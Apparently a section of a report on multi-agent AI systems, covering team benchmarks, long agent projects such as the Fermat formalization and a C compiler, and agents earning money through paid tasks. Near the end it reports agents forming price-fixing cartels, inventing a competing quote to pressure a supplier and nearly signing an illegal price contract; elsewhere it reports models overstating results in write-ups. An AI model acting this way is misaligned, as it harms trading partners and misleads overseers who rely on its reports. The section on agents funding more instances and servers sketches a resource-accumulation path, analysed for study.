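In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with small teams that had the same tools, instructions and total budget, a comparison missing from Cursor's test. They used nine models, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six kinds of task. Some teams had a lead agent, and in others every agent could talk to every other. In the simplest arrangement, the agents worked without contact and a program joined their answers.

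| Task | One agent | Team with a lead | Team without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Teams did almost exactly as well as single agents when averaged over all tasks and team types, but the results varied widely. On financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the lead then combined their findings. Dividing the work this way raised the success rate by 81%.

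Crafting in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps, each of which depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the six blocks and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the only necessary work. Every type of team did 39 to 70% worse than the single agent.

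Kim and colleagues' most robust statistical result is that teams gain less where a single agent already does well. Adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%. But single-agent success can't be the whole explanation. Single agents did equally well on financial analysis and command-line tasks, yet adding a lead improved financial analysis results by 81% and worsened command-line results by 19%. How well the task divides seems to matter at least as much. The command-line result is imprecise because it comes from only 20 tasks per configuration.

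The budgets were also tiny, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, so messages between agents used up many of the tokens they needed for reasoning. The study shows whether a team is a better use of a fixed amount of computing. A company that can give every instance a full budget doesn't face that limit, so some of the losses might shrink.

Adding agents soon stopped helping. On web research, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer when every agent could talk to every other. Kim and colleagues estimated that the number of turns grows with about the 1.7th power of team size. Extrapolated to ten agents, their formula gives 157 turns, compared with seven for one agent. Adding a lead didn't reduce the number of messages in these experiments. This is expected, since three agents without a lead form three pairs, and a lead with three workers also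 has three links. A hierarchy has fewer links only in larger groups.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar range for building applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, in which he argued that adding people to a late project makes it later.

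### Two agents in the same code

Unlike the separate questions in financial research, the parts of a program have to fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this with 652 pairs of features for real open-source programs. The features in each pair were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. Either one agent built both, or two agents built one each in separate copies of the program while exchanging messages. A pair counted as solved only if the merged program passed the tests for both features.

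Two agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 25% of the pairs of features, about half as many as one agent doing all the work. In a small trial of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. Four agents presumably had four features to get right instead of two, but that alone would have lowered success only to 47% if each feature had the same independent chance of success as with two agents.

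The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly improve success. They could agree on who would edit which lines without discussing what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but failed because they hadn't agreed on the values their functions should use. Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed attempts closely. The most common cause of failure, in 42% of them, was that one agent clearly announced its plan and the other didn't take it into account.

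Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, separated the effects of timing and information. In some of their tasks, two developers make unrelated requests that affect the same program. For example, one wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and the other wants to be able to reverse the order. The agents handling these requests may both rewrite the same line, each correctly for its own request. In other tasks, the two agents' parts must exchange data, and both agents must get the format right. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8.

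| Arrangement | Changes that clash | Parts that must connect |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent that delegates each request to a sub-agent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, each knowing that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
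| Two at once with messages, each shown the other's request | 56% | 83% |

Opus 4.8 did badly mainly when two instances worked at once without knowing each other's assignment. A single handoff, or a lead that saw both requests, recovered most of the loss at about the same cost. A planner in a tree is in the same position as that lead. Six combinations of open models and scaffolds also did much worse in parallel, but when one agent delegated the work, they lost more than Opus did. Their average on clashing changes fell from 60% to 46%.

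In 58% of the failures on clashing changes, both halves passed their own tests but no way of combining them worked, so better testing of each half would not have solved the problem. Messages between the agents often arrived too late or went unread. Even when the agents agreed on a sound design, they sometimes ruined the merge by formatting their code differently, or each left the merging to the other.

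When agents took turns making conflicting changes, the second overwrote the first one's work in 23% of handoffs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common, apparently because they mistook the other agent's work for a failed attempt at their own task. A handoff record can therefore do harm if it doesn't explain what the earlier work was for.

The percentages for clashing changes overstate the danger in ordinary projects, because Mediratta and colleagues kept only clashes that simple merging could not resolve. A good planner would try to avoid such splits, for instance by giving both sorting requests to the same worker.

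### Results with the models of 2026

Unorganized pairs of agents are still unreliable even with stronger models, but organizing the agents now often closes the gap with a single agent. In a rerun that CooperBench (2026) published in May, one agent solved 56% of the task pairs, two agents sharing a code repository solved 51%, and a team with a lead and a shared task list solved 61%. The team solved more than the single agent but took longer, with a median time of 4 minutes 23 seconds compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds.

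*Relic* (2026) found a larger effect on 47 pairs with Claude Opus 4.6. One agent solved 26, two ordinary peers solved only 13, and two peers in Relic's more organized system solved 28. The difference between 26 and 28 could easily be chance, but organizing the peers clearly made up for the loss seen with ordinary peers.

Stronger models also seem to lose less performance as teams grow. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for several agents in a simulated physical setting, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable, while a small open model's fell from 16.9% to 7.7%.

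Some newer systems gain from extra agents even when a single agent scores well above 45%, the level at which Kim and colleagues saw losses. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists OpenAI's own scores on a newer version of the command-line test, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8% alone and 91.9% with sub-agents. The setup with sub-agents may have used much more computing power, which Kim's study held constant. *DrugCoding* (2026) found that using several agents for drug discovery programming raised scores by only about half a percentage point on average. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 92.2% to 98.4%, while Claude Sonnet 5 and two Qwen models did slightly worse.

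Developers can also train a model to divide work. According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K2.5 to decide how many sub-agents to start and what to give them. On a test of difficult web searches, this raised its score from 60.6 to 78.4 and cut the waiting time by more than three quarters. Searching is easy to divide, so the result is weak evidence about sequential work. Kim and colleagues checked their findings on newer models only for web research, so the heavy losses in Minecraft were measured on 2025 models. Those teams also had to divide the task. A planner that can recognize a three-step job and do it alone would avoid most of that loss.

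## Long projects that chains and teams of agents have completed or failed

The team experiments so far used tasks that a single agent could finish in minutes or hours. During 2026, AI companies and engineers also put agents to work on projects that would take people months or years. Most of these projects ran once, without a comparison group, and the account usually comes from a company that sells AI models. They are still the most direct evidence on whether short episodes can be combined into very long projects. How much they show depends on how far people were involved in dividing the project, keeping its records, checking the results and fixing what went wrong.

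### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. *Formalizing* a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, in this case with the proof assistant Lean. People need far longer to do this than they would expect from the page count, because a proof written for human readers skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of published results, few of which exist in a form that Lean can use. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a formalization project funded from 2024 to 2029. In those five years, it aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

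A team of Claude agents finished the whole formalization in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic published the proof in September and says that dozens of agents worked on it, running an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems and is 13 million lines long.

The first attempts at the Fermat project failed. Agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. These attempts produced about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform for dividing up formal proofs. Tianyi Peng and Shuze Chen built Prove2Me with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind the platform. Peng, who also works at Anthropic, started the Fermat project.

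The platform's unit of work is a *card*, which holds one theorem statement and, eventually, its proof. When an agent can't prove a card directly, it can split the card into smaller statements and prove that together they imply the original. The platform links each card to the smaller ones, and any agent can look up which unproved cards are ready to work on. Statements and proofs are in separate files, so agents rarely have to edit the same one. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for results to reuse.

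The resulting graph served as both plan and memory. An agent starting on a card on day 6 needed only the statement and the results already available for proving it, not an account of the first five days. The graph was also more reliable than the feature lists of earlier coding scaffolds, because a card was marked "proved" only when Lean had accepted a proof, not when an agent reported success.

The agents wrote six billion tokens and proved roughly 30,300 theorems, which is about 200,000 tokens per theorem. That much would fit in one episode of a current model, but even a hundred agents sharing the whole project would each have had to write 60 million tokens. METR might not count the formalization as a single long task, since it splits into separate statements, but nobody had a list of those statements beforehand, and finding them was part of the work.

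A proof assistant rejects false proofs, but it can't stop agents from spending days trying to prove a false statement. In the project that Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* recounts day by day, other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. These checks caught several false statements. Agents found one on the morning of day 9, and less than three hours later they had corrected it and finished that whole branch of the proof. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false lemma, which another agent then refuted by computing a case the reviewer had only argued about.

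The agents were bad at estimating how long steps would take. On the morning of day 5, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. Another step labelled "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. One agent underestimated a lemma, allowing a few days for it when it depended on a result the project had estimated would take months. The wrong estimates probably did little harm, because agents could take any card that was ready and had no schedule to meet.

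People chose the theorem and wrote its one-line statement. During the run they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics, though Peng sometimes set priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument by three mathematicians and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other. The top-level division of the proof therefore came from human mathematicians, and the agents worked out the tens of thousands of smaller steps. Anthropic's staff also made the most important correction, replacing the scaffold when the agents could not keep track of the project.

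Prove2Me checks cards one at a time, so when the top of the graph was marked "proved", the proof had not yet been checked as a whole. Shortly after the last card closed, one agent told the project's readers that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled every card outside the platform, and a day later built them all as a single project. The team then ran two outside tools, including nanoda, a separate implementation of Lean's core.

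A second implementation is useful because proof assistants have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug in which two ways of running the same code gave different answers. That contradiction could be used to "prove" anything, including Fermat's theorem. Lean's developers merged the first fix within about three hours and the last within five days. The bug required a feature that adds an extra axiom, whereas the Claude proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

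Correctness aside, the proof has serious engineering defects. Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what might keep the proof out of Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. Claude answered that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Moving to a newer version of Lean changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. The main theorems cover only the special cases that the argument needs, so other mathematicians can't simply reuse them. The outcome resembles the decay of Peter Naur's compiler. Agents on Prove2Me worked in isolation, which let them avoid conflicts but gave them little reason to share code.

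Buzzard called the formalization extraordinary and thought others could build on it. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn a great deal from it about what formalization can now do, but nothing about mathematics, since the theorem was already known to be true.

### The same theorem in 28.7 hours

In November, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 formalized the theorem again. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they took 28.7 hours, wrote a third as many tokens as the first team and produced a proof one-seventh as long. They worked without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them.

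The November team had a great deal of help from the first run. Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, each with a one-line description. The first 59 were milestones and the last was the theorem itself. The agents also received the definitions used in the statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The first team had spent much of its effort choosing definitions and intermediate statements that were true and strong enough to support the next step. The November team still had to break the work between milestones into smaller steps.

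One agent was the lead and 999 were helpers. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. A shared database let them claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Each agent wrote Lean files in its own copy of the code and submitted them to a common version, where a program graded them. The only outside messages during the run were 19 automatic reminders to the lead, which gave the time remaining and encouraged it to continue.

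Before this run, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents on a shared machine because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. It solved this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine. A team of agents can therefore fail because of its infrastructure, not only because of poor reasoning or handoffs.

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first. If the first team had 50 agents, the second had 20 times as many and wrote a third as much in total, so dividing the work perfectly would have made it 60 times as fast. Many of the thousand agents may have spent much of the run waiting for other agents' results or for Lean to check a file. The average agent wrote about two million tokens, more than fit in a million-token context window, so many agents probably needed at least one compaction or fresh start.

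Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and $40 for Fable 5.2. At those prices, the agents' output would have cost a customer about $300,000 in the first run and $80,000 in the second. Input tokens would have cost extra.

The November run is consistent with the idea that better models no longer need a specialized platform, but the model, the number of agents, the scaffold and the starting materials all changed at once. A fair test would give the newer model only the one-line theorem and general tools.

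### A C compiler, a browser and a port

Software projects have weaker checkers than Lean. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the C programming language. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for three kinds of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

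An average session cost about $10 and added a net 50 lines to the program. If all 16 agents ran without a break, the average session lasted less than three hours. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours of human work, with wide error bars. A programmer who completed 200 lines a day would need 500 working days to write a program this size, which is over 300 times that horizon. Line count is a crude guide, but the finished compiler is clearly far beyond what any one session could have produced.

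There was no lead agent. Each agent ran in a loop that started a fresh session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file into a shared folder. If another agent had already claimed that task, git forced it to choose a different one. The agents' memory consisted of the code, its history, and progress files that Carlini had told them to update often. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

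Carlini mostly let the agents decide what to do next and spent most of his effort on their environment. He found test suites, wrote programs to check the results, and added tests when he noticed recurring mistakes. He also assigned agents special roles, such as merging duplicate code and criticizing the design. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic tests that rejected any change that broke existing features.

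Work nearly stopped when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Test suites contain hundreds of independent failures, so each of the 16 agents could take a different one. But the kernel is a single program that either runs or doesn't, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler that handles the kernel correctly, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and smaller selections could narrow it down. This let the agents work on different bugs at the same time again.

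So a person worked out how to divide the work when the agents most needed it divided, and the method depended on having a finished example of what they were building, in this case GCC. A team developing a new kind of product has no such example to compare against.

The compiler still has substantial defects. It can't produce compact enough code for an early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it hands that stage to GCC. Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still faulty. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because fixes frequently broke something else. His tests could detect these breakages, but the agents could no longer find changes that avoided them.

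Carlini gave earlier models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Adding more episodes therefore did not make up for a weaker model.

The agents read two billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of about 14 to one. If the two Fermat runs had the same ratio and no discount for repeated text, including the cost of reading would raise their estimates to about $1.2 million and $310,000. The real costs were probably much lower, because the discount for text that a model has recently processed is very large.

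Cursor's web browser, also from early 2026, was less successful. People set the goal, planner agents divided it among workers, and a git repository held the shared work, with up to about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin writes that the browser succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". Cursor's engineers then replaced git with their own system and moved on to SQLite, for which success is much more clearly defined than for a browser, which has to display countless untidy web pages in a way that people find acceptable.

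A *port*, which translates a working program into another language, is at the other extreme. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. The existing program already defined what to build, how to divide it into files and functions, and what counted as correct behaviour. A port is therefore good evidence that agents can carry out a very large amount of work, but weak evidence that they can plan it.

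Google (2026) reports that teams of agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a processor simulator from scratch whose timing differed from real hardware by 0.71%. The teams also solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, one of them with a proof of more than 40 pages that was checked by the proof assistant Lean.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In all of these software projects and the Fermat runs, someone already knew that the goal was achievable and roughly how to reach it. Nobody knew this about the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

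OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set an unreleased model to work on some supposedly easier problems and on every open Millennium Prize problem, a famous set of questions that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI put the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of the question. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.

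Nearly 100 agents then solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. They replaced the model with a more fully trained version when one became available.

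After the groups had explored different approaches, the researchers used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each and put them into new instructions for the others. They guided the successful group, which had around 10,000 agents running at once, this way. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the researchers to a bumblebee carrying information between groups. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

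The agents produced the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. Work on this one problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as the first Fermat run used. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the likely computing cost in the millions of dollars. At Fable 5.2's list price, the output tokens alone would cost $5.2 million, though OpenAI's cost per token may be very different.

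No person had finished this task, so there is no human completion time to compare with a time horizon. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would have been about 100 years. Each of them would have written around 13 million tokens on average, far more than one context window holds.

The origin of the ideas is less clear than the correctness of the proof. OpenAI says it began work after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covers the resulting dispute over credit. The dispute matters here because any ideas that came from outsiders would be another human contribution. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work, and that its own proof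 differs significantly. It also says it can't rule out that anonymized data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models.

The result also makes it hard to maintain a strong version of Steven Byrnes's claim that notes can't replace changes to a model's weights when a task needs new ideas, because agents working through messages and summaries found a proof that no textbook contained. The test was not clean, though, because OpenAI switched to a further-trained model during the work. The result also doesn't show how often such efforts succeed. The campaign used more than half of its 300 billion tokens on other problems, and OpenAI reported no solution to any of the other Millennium problems it had tried. But it withdrew agents from those problems early, so they are not fair examples of failure.

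### Research projects that fell short

Agents have done worse when asked to take AI research from an open question to a convincing result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors, who were best placed to judge, rejected both results because they thought the experiments did not answer the questions. Coding agents are good at building and running experiments, and a program can often check whether those run correctly, but deciding whether an experiment answers the question takes judgment.

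In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results, which could mislead later episodes in a chain. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

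### Whether a machine-checkable result explains the difference

| Project | What people supplied | Checker | Scale and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August 2026 | Theorem, published proof, platform, some priorities | Lean, with agents reviewing statements | Dozens of agents, 11 days, about $300,000 of output | Complete, but hard to reuse |
| Fermat, November 2026 | 60 statements, definitions, 47 proved lemmas | Lean | 1,000 agents, 28.7 hours, about $80,000 of output | Complete |
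| C compiler | Goal, tests, roles, the GCC method | Test suites and GCC | 16 agents, two weeks, just under $20,000 | Works, with large defects |
| Cursor's browser | Goal and scaffold | No complete test of a polished browser | Up to 1,000 sets of changes an hour | Proof of concept |
| Port of Bun | Original program, one supervising engineer | Original program's behaviour | 535,000 lines, 11 days | Complete |
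| Navier–Stokes | Choice of problem, redirection, ideas carried between groups | Lean, after the discovery | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, probably millions of dollars | New proof |
| Open-ended AI research | Two questions | The original authors | Two projects | Both rejected |
| New training method | Goal and budget | Measured gain | Thousands of dollars of experiments | 2% and 15% of the human gain |

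Every project that clearly reached its goal had a result that a machine could check or that could be compared with an existing program. The browser and the open-ended research had neither and fell short. This pattern is partly due to selection. Companies that want to demonstrate their agents choose projects whose results outsiders will accept, and a proof in Lean is among the most convincing. An agent team may also have completed a long project in marketing or law that went unreported because nobody could verify it well enough.

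The new training method doesn't fit a simple version of the explanation, because the models failed even though Epoch AI could measure the gain. The compiler shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The speed of its output and the size of its start-up code are easy to measure, but the agents could not bring either up to standard. A checker can reject bad work but doesn't supply the idea for better work, and a slow or expensive test allows few attempts.

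By OpenAI's account, the Navier–Stokes proof was verified in Lean only after the agents had found it, so Lean did not approve each step as it did for Fermat. For most of the 88 hours, the agents had to judge for themselves which partial arguments were worth pursuing, with help from the researchers' summaries. Stronger models may therefore be able to do without a formal check at every step, at least in fields where they reason as well as this model did here.

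Whether a project had a known route to follow explains some of the differences in outcome that checkability doesn't. Wiles's proof, GCC and the original Bun each showed that the goal was possible and suggested how to divide the work. The training method had no such guide. Neither did Navier–Stokes, which cost far more than any other project in the table and used a model that the public couldn't yet buy. Agents seem able to make up for the lack of a known route with a very large search if the model is strong enough, but the evidence for this is a single success.

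AI agents are also getting better at work that people have to judge. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and human graders decide whether a client would accept the result. Anthropic lists a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Most of these projects are far smaller than a compiler, but they are about the size of the pieces a planner would divide a larger job into.

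Correcting the process is the work that people have handed over to agents least. Anthropic changed platforms when its agents lost track of the Fermat project, and later gave each agent its own machine. Carlini found a way to divide the kernel, and OpenAI's researchers moved agents and ideas between groups. Only the November Fermat team worked from start to finish without human intervention, and it started with a route that an earlier team had already used.

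## Building up money and other resources through many small tasks

In all of those projects, a company or an engineer paid for the computing. An AI system might also earn the money itself by doing small paid jobs, then spend it on more episodes, a rented server or a person's help. Accumulating resources this way depends much less on the handoffs between episodes than continuing one long task does.

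Money depends less on memory than notes do. Suppose the tool library's agent goes on to build reservation pages for other clubs and has $900 in the bank. A later episode can spend that money on a server without knowing that $60 of it came from a chess club. It needs only access to the account, which may be a single stored key. A note about the double-booked ladder helps a later episode only if that episode reads it, understands it and has good reason to trust it. Some other resources also depend more on memory than money does. An agent with a customer list can still see whom to write to, but it will lose customers if it forgets what it promised them.

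The jobs also don't have to build on each other. An agent that succeeds half the time gets paid for about five of ten unrelated jobs, but it would almost never complete a chain of ten dependent jobs without checks along the way. An agent can therefore earn money from jobs well within its time horizon, and later episodes can spend it on things the first episode could not afford.

### When paid work covers its own costs

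An agent's money grows on average if it expects to earn more from each episode than the episode costs. Suppose an episode costs $4 and earns $10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The agent's balance then rises by $6 or falls by $4, a mean gain of $1. At these prices, the agent breaks even on average if it succeeds 40% of the time.

An agent with a positive mean gain can still go broke early on. If it starts with $10 and pays each bill at the end of the episode, three failures in a row will bankrupt it. For a starting reserve of *B* dollars, the chance of ever running out of money is

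$$P(\text{ruin}) \le e^{-rB}, \quad \text{where } \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-6r} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{4r} = 1$$

The second equation sets *r* so that e^(−*r* × balance) stays the same, on average, from one episode to the next. That quantity starts at e^(−*rB*) and is at least 1 once the balance hits zero, so the chance of reaching zero is at most e^(−*rB*). With *r* at about 0.082, this limit is 44% for an agent that starts with $10 and 4% for one that starts with $40. The exact chances are slightly lower, at about 40% and 3.5%.

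An agent that survives the early period can grow quickly by running more instances. It earns an average of $5 for every $4 it spends, so if it reinvested everything, its balance would grow by 25% a round and double about every three rounds, as long as there was enough work. For comparison, the November formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem produced output worth about $80,000 at list prices. A hundred instances that each did ten of these $10 jobs a day would make that much profit in 80 days on average.

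The model leaves out most of what makes business difficult. It treats each job as independent, but copies of one AI model tend to fail at the same things. If jobs came in batches of ten that all succeeded or all failed, the agent would gain $60 or lose $40 on each batch, and the upper bound on its chance of ruin when starting with $40 would rise from 4% to 72%. It would need to start with $400 to bring the bound back to 4%.

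Demand can fall too. If competition pushed the price of a job from $10 to $8, the mean gain would be zero, and the agent would be certain to run out of money eventually. Costs are also hard to predict. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026), the cost of running the same agent on the same task varied by up to 30 times, and agents could not predict what they would spend. An agent that can't tell whether a job will cost $4 or $40 can't turn down the jobs that would lose money.

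A bigger reserve doesn't help if the agent loses the whole account, whether to a fraudster or because a bank or platform closes it. If the chance of this were one in a thousand per episode, only 37% of agents would avoid it for 1,000 episodes.

### Simulated vending machines

The best-known test of whether models can make money over a long period is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation that gave each model $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent looked up wholesalers, ordered stock by e-mail and set prices. A sub-agent played the part of a person on site, filling the machine and collecting the cash. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from price, weather, day of the week and product variety. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the latest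 30,000 tokens, plus any notes it looked up.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final net worth averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who played once, for five hours and without preparation. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales. Net worth included unsold stock, and only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent believed its orders had arrived when they hadn't yet, so it could not stock the machine. It declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still being charged, and tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so limited memory probably wasn't the main cause. The run also shows that the independence assumption is too generous, since one false belief spoiled every later day of business.

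Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of Vending-Bench that covers a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. The new version adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs, which made both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

The latest published results, from August 2026, come from a variant in which several models run competing machines and can email each other. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, though the estimate doesn't account for competition. Stronger models have been released since then.

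Some of the models' tactics would be illegal or risky in a real market. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 made up a lower competing quote to pressure a supplier, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Simulated balances may therefore overstate what an agent could earn lawfully, but they may also understate what a less scrupulous agent could earn, since the simulations offer only a few ways to cheat.

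Researchers have since built similar tests around online stores and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), which reviews them, points out that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded or failed. It scores each site separately and tracks how performance changes as the business grows.

### A real shop and two charity appeals

Anthropic and Andon Labs also put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

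The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared after Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 and got better tools and instructions. The shop expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item.

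A second agent, brought in as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. An agent that made only custom merchandise worked better, probably because its role was clearly separate.

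People did much of the work. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so a person checked every purchase. Staff delivered the goods, filled the shelves and stepped in when a deal went wrong. Both agents were once ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee objected. The customers were Anthropic staff, who had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for bargains. Anthropic's report omits the cost of running the models, so it is unclear whether the shop would have met the condition for growth.

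Andon Labs' other machines come closer to being self-supporting businesses. By August 2025 the company had installed seven, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents made all the business decisions and could ask the company to help with ordering and restocking for a fee. An agent can run a shop without a body if it can pay for such help and someone is willing to provide it.

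The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together on open-ended goals, has tested whether agents can raise money for charity. In 2025 four agents collected $1,984 in a month, according to AI Digest, which runs the experiment. A year later, much more capable agents raised about $510. Their donation page had set a goal of $5,000 (AI Village, 2026).

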